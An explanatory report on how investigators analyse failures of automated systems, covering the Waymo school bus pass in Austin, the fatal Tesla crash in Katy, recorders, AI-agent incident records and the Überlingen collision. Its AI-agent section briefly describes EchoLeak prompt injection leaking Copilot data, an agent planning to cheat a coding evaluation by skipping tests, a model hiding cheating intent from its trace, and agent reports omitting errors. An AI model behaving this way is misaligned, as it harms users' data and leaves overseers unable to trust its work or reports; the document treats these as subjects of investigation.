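# Failure analysis of automated systems: how investigators trace what a system observed, did and was permitted to do

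## The four questions an investigator asks

Failure analysis of automated systems is the study of how they cause harm or come close to it. An *automated system* senses or reads something, selects an action and carries it out without a person performing each step. Examples include autopilots, driverless taxis, infusion pumps, the software that pushes changes to a company's servers, and *AI agents*, which are built on language models and use tools to act on files, accounts, services or machines. When one of these systems goes wrong, investigators ask what it observed, what it did, which check should have stopped it, and what it would have done if it had held back.

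### A school bus on East Oltorf Street

The four questions are easy to apply to a minor event in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, released on 3 March 2026.

At about 7:55 on a clear, dry morning, a school bus heading west stopped in the right-hand lane to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms, the signs that swing out from the driver's side, were extended. An empty Jaguar I-Pace operated by the robotaxi company Waymo approached from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus on the bus's side of the road. The Waymo sent a question to *remote assistance*, staff elsewhere who give driverless vehicles information or advice but do not drive them: "is this a school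 bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus in the lane to the Waymo's right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo then passed the bus while the stop arms were still extended, and a car behind it did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and none hit anyone.

The NTSB marks all these facts as preliminary and subject to change. It has not named a probable cause, and by early December 2026 it had not published a final report. This is consistent with the wait of 12 to 24 months that Phil Koopman, a long-time specialist in self-driving car safety, predicted in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. The board has also added an incident of 25 March to the investigation, according to Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. The title of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led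 to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) reports a finding that the board has not made.

### The loop

Almost any automated system runs through the same cycle:

sensing → state estimate → choice → gate → action → feedback, and back to sensing

The software uses raw input from sensors to build a *state estimate*, its working description of the world at a given moment, such as a stationary bus ahead with its lights flashing. It then chooses an action that suits the estimate. A *gate* is any check, technical or human, that the action must pass before it takes effect. Once it takes effect, the action changes the world, for example by moving a vehicle, delivering a dose or deleting a file, and the sensors pick up the change. The cycle continues while a person thinks. In a reply dated 17 February 2026 and published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Waymo explained that its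 driving system keeps making its own decisions while it waits for an agent's answer.

Remote assistance is hard to classify in this scheme. The Austin agent's "No" was an input to the state estimate, because it was a claim about whether the signals were on. It may also have worked as a gate, if a "Yes" would have kept the car where it was.

Authority and authorisation both matter at the gate. *Authority* is how much a system can change, including the size, speed, number and reach of its actions. *Authorisation* is permission for a particular actor to take a particular action under stated conditions. Waymo's letter gives its remote agents very little authority, since they cannot steer or drive the car. Tesla's reply to the senator describes more, because its remote staff may drive a vehicle as a last resort, at no more than 10 mph. But an agent who cannot steer may still hold the authorisation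 that sets a car moving. In Austin, a car moved just after one wrong word from an agent.

An *interlock* is a gate built into hardware or software that prevents an action while a condition is unmet, even if someone mistakenly says to proceed. A car would have one if it could not pull away while its own cameras detected a school bus's extended stop arm. Waymo has not published whether its cars have one.

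### Four answers from one event

**What did the system observe?** It evidently observed enough to stop, and it did so before any human driver. The question it then sent doesn't necessarily mean it was unsure about the signals, because Waymo's letter describes the system asking for context in ambiguous situations "even if the ADS can confidently proceed" (ADS stands for automated driving system). The software may already have had the right answer.

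Investigators also ask what the agent observed, but nobody has published what was on the screen in Novi. In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, Senator Edward J. Markey's office asks whether a slow connection showed the agent an outdated picture. Delay seems unlikely to be the full explanation, because Waymo gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds to its American centres and the stop arms were still out when the car went past. However, a median does not describe one particular connection. School Bus Fleet also relays a local report that Waymo was working with the school district on tests of stop-arm lighting patterns, which makes a perception problem possible but does not establish one. If the fault lies in what was observed, the remedy is better sensing or a better picture for the agent.

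**What did it do?** This is the best-established part of the record. The car stopped, asked the agent a question, started again and drove past. The agent gave a one-word answer, and the car's own software did the driving. But these actions reveal little about their cause. Waymo had already recalled its software because cars had set off again too early beside school buses. In those cases, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software had judged that the car might be in the bus's way. A remedy aimed at the action itself would restrict what the system may do near a school bus, however the software interprets the signals. It might bar the car from passing until the bus has moved off.

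**Which gate failed?** At least two gates could have failed. One is the agent, who gave a wrong answer, whatever the reason (a poor image, haste, a badly worded question). Waymo's letter describes "instant decertification for mistakes", followed by remedial training, so Waymo treats the agent as the gate that failed.

The other candidate is the software's own check on the advice it receives. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), published five weeks after the event in Austin, describes remote advice as something the system can use or reject. Senator Markey's staff think the event casts doubt on such assurances, which all seven companies they questioned had given. They are a political office interpreting a preliminary page, but their point is fair within limits, because the advice was wrong and the car acted in line with it.

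Under a narrower explanation, Waymo's statement would be true but the gate would still be inadequate. The letter is most specific about path suggestions, which the system rejects if they are unsafe in real-time conditions. The agent in Novi supplied a fact, not a path, and a check that looks for obstacles could find a clear lane and let the car go, even though going was illegal. If that is what happened, retraining agents would not fix the gate. The system would need to compare the agent's answer with what the cameras show and keep the car still when the two disagree.

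Engineers also ask whether a check that breaks down blocks the action (*fail-closed*) or lets it through (*fail-open*). The public record does not show whether the Waymo would have waited if no answer had come from Michigan. Waymo wrote in its letter that the system resolves the "vast majority" of its requests before an agent answers, so a car does not always wait for a reply.

**What would appropriate non-action have been?** *Appropriate non-action* is the holding back that the information available at the time called for, whether waiting, stopping, asking, refusing or keeping the last good state. Investigators often have to argue about what that was, but in this case the Texas Legislature's *Transportation Code* specifies it. A driver who meets a stopped school bus with its signals on, from either direction, must stop and may not proceed until the bus moves, the bus driver signals to go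 ahead, or the signals go off. The only exception is for a physically divided road, and under the code a left-turn lane, which East Oltorf Street has, does not divide a road. The Waymo should therefore have stayed stopped, and neither the other cars passing the bus nor the remote agent in Michigan changed that.

The car could also easily have stayed where it was. It was already close to a *safe state*, a condition in which a system can remain without causing or worsening harm, and waiting would have delayed the traffic behind it only briefly. An aircraft, by contrast, cannot stop in mid-air, so its critical functions must be *fail-operational*, able to keep working after a fault. A driverless car can stop, but stopping in a fast lane would be dangerous, so when it cannot continue its trip it should reach a *minimal risk condition*, a stable stopped state, typically at the side of the road.

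Companies can also suspend service. According to Koopman, the Austin school district asked Waymo to do this during school bus hours, and Waymo refused. Such a remedy requires only a rule for when a fleet must stop operating, not new software.

None of these answers establishes a cause yet. Blaming the pass on the agent's "No" is a *counterfactual* claim, a claim about what would have happened if one thing had been different. The claim is that the car would have stayed if the agent had answered "Yes". That is plausible, but the NTSB has so far reported only that the agent answered and then the car moved. Senator Markey's staff go further, writing that the car was "relying on" the answer. It is also unclear whether the passing traffic mattered. It may turn out to be a *contributing factor*, a condition that made the event more likely or worse without setting it off, if other cars driving by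 influenced the agent or the software.

### Who investigates, and to what end

Several bodies have looked at Waymo and school buses, and they are not all trying to find out the same thing.

Safety boards investigate accidents to prevent future ones. In aviation, the international standard is *Annex 13* (2024) of the UN's International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which makes prevention the sole objective of an investigation and excludes blame and liability. ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) requires any proceedings about blame to run separately. ICAO's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* explains that the country where the accident happened leads the investigation, and the countries of registry, operator, design and manufacture may each appoint a representative. A preliminary report is due within 30 days, and the annex encourages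 a public final report within 12 months. The usual argument for excluding blame is that people talk more freely when the interviewer is not building a case against them.

The NTSB applies the same principle to roads, railways, pipelines and ships. Its rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) describe its investigations as fact-finding with no adverse parties. The board concludes by determining one or more probable causes and issuing safety recommendations. It can subpoena records, and it alone decides how to test the evidence. Other government agencies may join an investigation, but they do not take part in determining the probable cause.

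The board is less independent than this sounds, because it relies on "parties", organisations whose staff or products were involved and who can lend technical experts. In Austin the parties are the school district and Waymo, so the company under investigation helps to gather the facts. The rules are meant to limit this conflict of interest. Party representatives may not hold legal positions or speak for insurers or claimants, and as far as practicable they must not have been directly involved in the accident. They must sign an NTSB form that forbids withholding any relevant information. A party that reviews its own procedures after the accident must hand over its findings. The arrangement is uneasy, but outsiders would probably struggle to understand a proprietary driving system without its makers' help.

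The board's recommendations are not binding. Koopman lists six on automated vehicles, the oldest from 2015, for which the board rated the government's responses unacceptable.

The regulator, in this case the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is the investigator that can press a manufacturer into a recall. It asks a narrower question, which is whether the product has a safety defect and whether the manufacturer has fixed it. It can open an inquiry on little evidence. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, the notice that opened its inquiry in October 2025, rests on a single media report from Atlanta. In November 2026 the agency began to examine whether Waymo's recall had worked, because most of the incidents came after the fix, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported. A finding of defect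 leads to a repair, but NHTSA doesn't have to explain why a person in Michigan answered "No".

A court hearing a traffic case needs even less explanation. Under the Texas code, passing the bus is a misdemeanour with a fine of $500 to $1,250 for a first offence, and after a second conviction the judge may suspend the driver's licence for up to six months. Suspension can only penalise a driver who holds a licence. Koopman points out that a person with dozens of such violations would probably no longer be driving, while Waymo had faced no visible consequence from the state.

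Companies investigate themselves first and have the best evidence, but they also choose what to emphasise. When the NTSB opened its investigation in January, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, stressed that no collision had occurred and said he was confident that the company's cars were safer around school buses than human drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). Koopman's rough estimate is that Waymo's cars break school bus rules perhaps ten times as often as people do. These statements can both be true, because Peña was talking about safety and pointing to collisions, while Koopman was counting violations.

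Waymo probably has the facts that would settle the Austin case, such as what the agent saw and what the software did with the answer. In its letter, the company says it logs every interaction between an agent and a vehicle, but it declines to share incident-level logs with the senator, calling them confidential business information. But the NTSB can demand such records, and federal rules allow it to publish confidential material when a key finding or the probable cause depends on it.

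## Recovering what the system saw and did

Investigators learn what a system observed and did mainly from the records it made while running. Witnesses help, but they may misunderstand which mode a machine was in, or remember nothing. After a fatal crash in Katy, Texas, in June 2026, the car's records showed that the driver's account was wrong on one point but did not settle others.

### The crash in Katy

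At about 8:03 p.m. on 19 June, a Tesla Model 3 was driving east on Rose Hollow Lane, a residential street with a 30 mph limit. It continued straight through the junction where the street ends and crashed into a house, killing 76-year-old Martha Avila. The driver, Michael Butler, was delivering food. According to court documents described in ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026), he told investigators he last remembered being on Highway 6 with the car in full self-driving mode, and then "passed out".

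The NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary page released on 15 July, draws on data recovered from the car. Butler had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), driver-assistance software despite its name, and then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car was doing more than 70 mph when it crashed. According to the court documents, its speed was 73 mph and the pedal was fully down for six seconds. They also allege that he never braked.

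The Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) contrasts the driver's claim with the board's finding, but the two are compatible. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping, defines an override as a driver's input that takes priority "while the system is still active". If Tesla's software works the same way, self-driving was on while Butler's foot set the speed. It is more useful to ask who or what controlled the speed, and who or what controlled the steering, at each moment.

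There is strong evidence about the car's speed but little about its steering. The court documents allege that the car should have turned left but the steering wheel turned right. The NTSB describes a junction where all traffic must turn right. The planned left turn may belong to an earlier junction, perhaps the one where the car allegedly rolled through a stop sign, but nobody has published a timeline showing where it was due.

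A pedal reading also doesn't explain why the foot was there. Butler may have fainted, mistaken one pedal for the other, or wanted to go faster. The court documents list phone searches such as "Tesla FSD too timid", which suggest he may have wanted to go faster. They also report that tests found no seizure, stroke, heart attack, alcohol or street drugs. These findings weaken his account somewhat, but a simple faint may leave no trace, and impatience with the software is poor evidence of what he did that evening. Butler faces a manslaughter charge, and the NTSB has not determined a probable cause.

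Before the board published anything, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, posted the 100% accelerator figure in June and said the pedal stayed pressed after the crash, according to ABC News' *Texas man charged with manslaughter in Tesla crash that killed a woman* (2026). The family's lawyer said that Tesla's cars send a "collision snapshot" to its servers. Shepardson (2026), in *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says*, reported that the board had confirmed Elluswamy's statement. The match makes tampering unlikely, but both figures presumably come from the same pedal sensor, so it doesn't rule out a sensor error.

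Video of the crash and a simple calculation each provide a separate check on the speed. If the car was nearly stationary when the six seconds began, it needed an average acceleration of about 5.4 metres per second squared to reach 73 mph, a little over half the acceleration due to gravity. An electric car can do that with the accelerator pedal fully pressed, so the speed is consistent with the pedal reading.

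### Building the timeline

Investigators first make sure the records aren't lost. A recorder with limited memory overwrites old data as it runs. After a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in January 2024, the cockpit voice recorder recorded over the sound of the event. Investigators therefore cut the recorder's power once it is safe to do so, copy the memory and work on the copy. With cloud software, they ask the operator to suspend automatic deletion. They also need the exact software version, because a later update can change the behaviour they are trying to explain.

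Next they align the clocks, which rarely agree. They look for an event that appears in two records, such as an impact that shows up as a jolt in a car's data and as a frame of security video. One shared event gives the offset between the clocks. Two shared events also reveal whether one clock runs fast. If clock A shows the events at times a₁ and a₂, and clock B shows them at b₁ and b₂, then a moment b on clock B corresponds on clock A to

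a = a₁ + (b − b₁) × (a₂ − a₁) / (b₂ − b₁)

The formula assumes that the drift between the clocks is steady and that neither clock was reset in between.

Investigators then have to classify each entry as a raw input, a state estimate, a command or a physical effect. Confusing a command with its effect can be disastrous. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a panel light went out when the control system sent a relief valve the command to close. The valve had stuck open, but the operators took the unlit light to mean that it was shut. In Katy, the pedal position is an input and the speed is an effect. The turn of the steering wheel is harder to classify because either the driver's hands or the car's steering motor could have caused it. Investigators would need the motor's commands, or the force on the wheel, to tell which.

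Finally, investigators mark the gaps in the record. A blank field may mean that nothing happened, that the sensor had failed, or that the recorder was not designed to capture that item. UN Regulation 160 on crash recorders in cars (published on EUR-Lex) removes some of this ambiguity by requiring the recorder to log sensor failures. In the Katy case, the published material does not cover what the software detected ahead, whether it warned the driver, or what any camera inside the car captured. Tesla or the NTSB may well hold some of this information.

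### What each recorder keeps

| Recorder | What it captures | How long | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight data recorder | Speed, altitude, heading, engine data, pilots' control inputs, positions of control surfaces | At least 25 hours | What the crew saw, and their reasons |
| Cockpit voice recorder | Speech, radio calls, alarms and other sounds | 2 hours on many older airliners, 25 on newer ones | Gestures, glances and what the screens displayed |
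| Vehicle event data recorder | Speed, pedal use, seat belts and airbags around a crash | Seconds | Events that do not trigger it; what a driving system perceived |
| Data storage under UN Regulation 157 | Time-stamped changes of control, emergency manoeuvres, failures, collisions | Roughly six months of use | Images, detected objects, how far a pedal moved |
| Infusion pump log | Key presses, programmed dose and rate, alarms, overridden warnings | Until the memory fills, which varies by model | Which drug was in the bag, and how much reached the patient |
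| Software trace | The path of a request through a company's services, with timings and errors | Often days or weeks, as the company chooses | Requests left out of the sample; steps that nobody instrumented |

The flight data recorder is the best of these for separating commands from effects, because it stores both the pilot's input and the position of the control surface. A pump log is less useful for this because it may show that the motor turned as programmed even when a kinked line or a wrong bag changed what the patient received.

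Car recorders differ mostly in how much they keep from before a crash. US rules long required only five seconds at two samples a second, which would have missed the start of the six-second run in Katy. In December 2024 NHTSA adopted a standard of 20 seconds at ten samples a second. At 73 mph a car covers about 16 metres between samples at the old rate and about 3 metres at the new one. A UN working group debated the same two rates in March 2026 and chose ten samples a second, according to its notes on GlobalAutoRegs. Manufacturers objected to the burden, but regulators said they needed the detail to reconstruct accidents.

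Regulation 157 applies to systems that steer and control speed at up to 130 km/h on roads without pedestrians or oncoming traffic. It requires a different kind of record, with an entry each time the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre, suffers a severe failure or detects a collision. Each entry must include a reason, a date and a time accurate to within a second, and the log must preserve the order of entries that share a timestamp. The software version in use must be identifiable. When the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest ones. A footnote in the United Nations text equates 2,500 timestamps with six months of use.

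The list of reasons is unusually well suited to a case like Katy. The log has one code for when the driver presses the accelerator while holding the steering wheel and the system switches off, and another for when the accelerator input leads the system to ask the driver to take over. Such an entry would help establish who was steering. But the regulation does not cover Tesla's software on a Texas street, where the driver remains fully responsible for driving.

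A list of switches and warnings cannot explain why a car braked, because it omits what the system took to be in front of it. This omission matters more when nobody is driving, because the system "could be the only witness" to a collision, as SAE International's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021) points out. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's first rules for fully driverless systems, adopted on 24 June 2026, make a data storage system compulsory. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* describes a record that combines time-stamped entries with continuous data on the vehicle's motion and sensors around a triggering event. One amendment to the draft rules, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, made camera images mandatory from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after.

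A recorder that saves data only after a collision does not capture near misses. The Waymo in Austin touched nothing when it passed the school bus, so such a recorder would have kept no data from that event, and investigators would have depended entirely on the company's own logs. In March 2026, the working group was still discussing how to define near misses. A month earlier, it had also left the question of fire-resistant storage unresolved.

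### Records for AI agents

AI agents have no standard recorder. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out what one would need to record. It borrows from aviation accident investigation and sorts the possible causes of incidents into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors, each of which requires different evidence.

*System factors* are weaknesses that an agent carries from one job to the next. They can come from its training data or the feedback used to train it, for example if attackers planted false material or raters rewarded flattery. The learning method may also make a model memorise private details or reinforce the wrong goal. The system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, may be vague or accidentally encourage bad behaviour. In May 2025, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to raise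 claims of white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Finally, the scaffolding, the ordinary code that connects the model to its user and tools, may fail to filter a malicious input.

To test for system factors, an investigator needs the system prompt, the scaffolding's logs, technical documentation and a log of changes to each version. Even the developer may struggle to identify the cause. After an April 2025 update made GPT-4o sycophantic, OpenAI could only suggest that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had caused the problem in combination.

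*Contextual factors* are specific to the job. The task may be unclear, short of time or money, or in conflict with other instructions. A tool may be unavailable, faulty, insecure or more powerful than the job requires, or it may not show its errors to the agent. Information may be missing, outdated or false, or it may contain a *prompt injection*, text planted to make the agent follow an attacker's instructions. The relevant evidence is the user's prompt, the outside material the agent read, and a record of each tool's version, what it allowed the agent to do, who supplied the credentials, which errors it returned, and its state (such as the contents of a shopping cart) before, during and after use.

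*Cognitive errors* are the visible mistakes closest to the harm, and they usually have causes of the other two types. The agent may overlook an input (observation), misread what it means (understanding), choose badly among options (decision-making) or carry out a sound choice incorrectly (action execution). For example, a coding agent adding payments to a website might miss an existing function, misunderstand what a subscription is, build its own card form when a safer one exists, or forget to handle errors. Investigators tell these errors apart by comparing the agent's responses and actions with its *reasoning trace*, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. The labels describe behaviour and do not imply that the agent has a humanlike mind.

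Ezell and colleagues also recommend keeping the model version, settings and random seeds so that investigators can rerun the incident. The rerun may still come out differently if a web page or an outside service has changed since.

The framework's worked example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant give away confidential data without its user doing anything. The scaffolding let the instructions in and the data out, and the email supplied the context. The cognitive error is unknown. The model may have mistaken the attacker's text for a request from its user, or it may have recognised the text as malicious and complied anyway. These faults call for different repairs. The framework is good at generating such hypotheses, but outsiders cannot test them in this case without the logs.

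### An agent's account of itself

An AI agent's own explanation is the easiest evidence to get from it, but it is weak evidence. When a person asks an agent why it deleted a file, the model generates new text rather than looking up a stored reason. If the transcript of the job is still in its context, the model can read it as an outsider would and may summarise it well, but anything it adds about its motives is a guess written in the first person. This applies to the agent's written "confession" in the PocketOS case and to a research agent's inaccurate description of its own incident.

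Reasoning traces are better evidence because the model produces them before it acts. OpenAI's researchers caught one agent planning in its trace to cheat on a coding evaluation by skipping the tests. But a trace may not reflect the computation that led to the action, and training can make it less revealing. The same researchers found that a model penalised for writing about cheating could learn to hide its intention and still cheat. An investigator who relies on a trace should therefore find out whether the developer rewarded or penalised the model for what its traces contained.

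An agent's final report can also mislead by omission, for example by not mentioning that a missing file blocked part of the work. Where tool logs exist, an investigator can easily check for this by listing every error the tools returned and seeing which ones the report leaves out.

Self-reports are still useful as leads. If an agent's report attributes an action to a misleading instruction, the investigator can search the inputs for that instruction, remove it and run the job again several times. The investigator can also give the model a transcript containing an action it never took and ask for its reasons. If it explains the invented action just as fluently, its explanation of the real one deserves little weight.

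### Duties to log and report

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains both kinds of duty for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months. Article 73 requires them to report a serious incident to the authorities within 15 days of learning of it, within 10 days if someone has died, and within two days if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. It also requires them to tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes.

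The Act originally set most of these rules to start on 2 August 2026, and a year later for AI built into regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk requirements, to December 2027 at the latest for most listed uses and August 2028 for products. It is therefore unsafe to rely on the dates in the 2024 text without checking for amendments. Separate rules require makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. A draft of the accompanying code of practice called for a root cause analysis, but as Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025, the EU had not explained how to conduct one.

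In the United States, NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving or driver assistance. Under the version in force since 16 June 2025, a company has five days to report a crash in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or the vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist. The order applies if the system was in use at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash, so a company cannot leave out a crash just because the driver took over at the last moment. A six-second override like the one in Katy falls well within that window. The order covers only crashes, so it does not apply when a robotaxi illegally passes a school bus and hits nobody.

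### Privacy and secrecy

Detailed records can expose the people in them. A car's log can reveal where its owner goes, and an agent's log may contain private emails, passwords or medical questions. One way to protect people is to record less. UN Regulation 160 leaves out the vehicle's identity and location, information about the driver, and the date and time of the event. EU rules add protection against manipulation and provide for anonymised data. Without a time, however, investigators have more trouble aligning a record with others. Regulation 157 offers a sensible compromise where national law requires one. The log can give the number of seconds before the crash trigger instead of the clock time.

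Another reply is to record everything but restrict who can see it. Under US law, for example, the NTSB may publish relevant parts of a cockpit voice recording's transcript but not the audio. Ezell and colleagues propose something similar for agents, with redacted logs in the incident report and complete logs available to investigators on request. They propose that developers keep everything for a default period, and for longer after an incident, or from the outset if an agent handles money or other sensitive matters. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed with some business customers to store nothing unless the law requires it. These agreements protect confidential work but may leave investigators with no logs to request.

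People also worry about how the data will be used. The UN group that designed the storage rules for automated driving said its main aims were to monitor safety and establish when the system was in control, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs. It accepted that others could use the data to decide liability. In Katy, data from the car helped support a manslaughter charge within two weeks. A driver has reason to object to that use, but the same data could clear a driver whose car accelerated on its own.

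Companies also object that logs and documentation reveal trade secrets. Investigators can address much of this objection by examining the system on the company's premises or through a secure connection, without taking the model away. But the public then has to trust the few people who have seen the evidence. Ezell and colleagues suggest releasing part of the incident data or reporting regularly on trends, though they concede that regulators may lack the expertise to analyse the confidential material.

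## From a timeline to causes: the methods of accident analysis

A timeline gives the order of events but does not show which events mattered, or why. Engineers have several methods for working that out. These differ in what they count as a cause, so they can lead to different explanations of the same accident and to different repairs. The mid-air collision near Überlingen, in southern Germany, is a good test of the methods because both crews were following instructions, one from a machine and the other from a person.

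### The collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154M flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft flying from Bergamo to Brussels were approaching each other at right angles, both at 36,000 feet. They collided, killing all 71 people on board, 69 of them in the Tupolev. Germany's federal air accident bureau (BFU) reconstructed the accident from flight recorders, radar data and radio recordings in its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

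Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that tracks nearby aircraft through their radio transponders. It first warns the crew of traffic. If the danger persists, it commands one aircraft to climb and the other to descend. TCAS measures danger in seconds:

τ = distance between the aircraft / speed at which they are closing

At that height, TCAS typically issues its warning 48 seconds before closest approach and its command at 35 seconds (Ladkin, 2004, *Causal Analysis of the ACAS/TCAS Sociotechnical System*). The two aircraft were closing at about 710 knots, so they covered 6.9 nautical miles in 35 seconds. That night the controllers in Zurich, who managed this part of German airspace, had to keep aircraft at the same height at least 7 nautical miles apart. A controller who noticed this conflict only as he was losing that separation would therefore give his instruction at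 almost the same moment as TCAS issued its command.

Only one controller was in the room. His colleague had gone to rest at about 21:15, an unofficial practice that managers had tolerated for years. Technicians had disconnected the direct phone lines to neighbouring centres and switched the radar to a fallback mode, which removed the visual warning of conflicts. The controller then had to use a second workstation and a second radio frequency to handle a delayed Airbus approaching Friedrichshafen.

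| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:30:11 | The Tupolev's crew calls Zurich. The Boeing, 64 nautical miles away, has just reached the same height |
| 21:33:36 | Controllers in Karlsruhe, alerted by their own system, begin trying to phone Zurich |
| 21:33:49 | Last moment at which a normal descent would preserve the required separation |
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The Zurich controller orders the Tupolev down to 35,000 feet |
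| 21:34:56 | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. Both descend |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his order, then gives the wrong bearing for the other aircraft |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports a TCAS descent, but the controller does not hear it |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

A copilot with no official duties on the Tupolev flight pointed out that TCAS had issued a "climb" command. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down.

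The BFU named two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew descended against the TCAS command. It also named three systemic causes. One was the contradictory rules on using TCAS, and the other two were failures by the Swiss air traffic company's management in managing night staffing. The aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had obeyed TCAS. The controller's late order would also have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted.

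### Working backwards from the collision

A *fault tree* starts with the accident and works back to the failures that could produce it. Engineers usually draw one while designing a system, to estimate risk, but Ladkin (2012), in *Root Cause Analysis*, notes that investigators also used fault trees after the Deepwater Horizon disaster. The inputs are possible failures and, where available, their probabilities. AND joins failures that must all happen, while OR joins failures of which one is enough. A small tree for two aircraft on crossing courses might read:

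collision = controller fails to separate them AND TCAS fails to separate them

TCAS fails = equipment fault OR Boeing crew flies against its command OR Tupolev crew flies against its command

The tree leaves out avoidance by sight, because the BFU found that darkness and the closing speed ruled it out. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the controller fails in one encounter in 1,000, the equipment in 1% and each crew in 5%. If the failures are independent, an analyst multiplies across AND. For OR, the analyst multiplies the chances that each failure does *not* happen and subtracts the result from 1:

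P(TCAS fails) = 1 − 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.107

P(collision) = 0.001 × 0.107 ≈ 0.00011

But the failures at Überlingen were not independent. The BFU assumes that the Tupolev's crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not already ordered a descent. Suppose a late order raises that crew's chance of flying against TCAS from 5% to 50%, and every failure by the controller is a late order. TCAS then fails with a probability of about 0.53, and the risk of collision becomes 0.00053, five times the earlier figure. A fault tree can therefore represent conflicting authority, but only if the analyst already suspects the conflict and stops multiplying the probabilities as if the failures were independent. The method also encourages analysts to look for broken parts, and neither TCAS unit was broken.

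*Why-Because Analysis* produces a graph of an accident's causes and does not need probabilities. The analyst collects facts and selects the accident as the event to explain. For each pair of facts, the analyst applies the *counterfactual test*: if A had not happened, and the world had otherwise stayed as similar as possible, would B still have happened? If not, A is a necessary causal factor of B, and the analyst draws an arrow from A to B. The graph for an airline accident typically has 30 to 120 boxes.

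At Überlingen, the Tupolev's descent passes the test because the Boeing would have passed beneath it if the Tupolev had stayed level. Ladkin applies the same test to the Boeing, whose crew left 36,000 feet only because TCAS commanded a descent. If they had stayed there, he estimates that the Tupolev would have passed some 600 feet below them. The collision height given by the BFU implies a gap of about 1,100 feet, which strengthens his argument. He concludes that the use of TCAS was a necessary causal factor in the collision, even though the equipment worked as designed.

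That conclusion is uncomfortable but sound, because the BFU accepted that the controller's order would have prevented the collision if the aircraft had not had TCAS, even though it did not list TCAS itself as a cause. The result applies only to this encounter and does not show that aircraft would be safer without TCAS, which also prevents collisions when controllers miss a conflict.

Some striking facts are not causes by this test. In Zurich, an audible alarm sounded at 21:35:00 and nobody in the room heard it. But the controller had already seen the conflict and given his order, so the aircraft would probably have collided even if someone had heard the alarm.

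A second test checks whether the factors listed for an event are together enough to produce it. The controller's order cannot fully explain why the Tupolev kept descending after 21:34:56, because its crew could have obeyed TCAS instead. The analyst has to add another factor, such as the commander's belief that the controller had priority, and then explain that belief. This leads to the aircraft's operations manual, which described air traffic control as the basic means of avoiding collisions but elsewhere prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS command. Why-Because Analysis is therefore good at exposing conflicts of authority, provided that investigators include the manuals among the facts.

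The test is less certain when it concerns people. Karlsruhe's controllers first tried to call 13 seconds before the last moment for a normal descent. A working line might have saved both aircraft, but only if the Zurich controller had picked up the phone at once. After the lines came back at 21:34:37, three calls from Karlsruhe reached his desk, and he answered none. He was busy with the conflict by then and probably did not know the phones were working again.

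Philosophers also object that if two faults would each have caused an accident alone, neither is necessary, so neither passes the test. Defenders reply that the analyst can often describe the accident more precisely, for example by its exact time or manner, so that only one fault explains it.

### Layers of defence, layers of organisation

James Reason's *Swiss cheese model* treats each defence as a slice of cheese and each weakness as a hole. An accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes are mistakes made on the day, while others have existed for years. An analyst lists the defences, finds the hole in each and asks how long it had been there. At Überlingen, the second controller was resting, the visual warning was off, the phone lines were disconnected and the Tupolev's crew overrode TCAS.

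The picture makes it hard to blame only the last person involved, but it is misleading about the final minute. The controller's order and the TCAS command would each have worked alone, and the danger came from combining them. In the model, every extra slice makes the system safer, so it does not easily account for two defences that interfere with each other.

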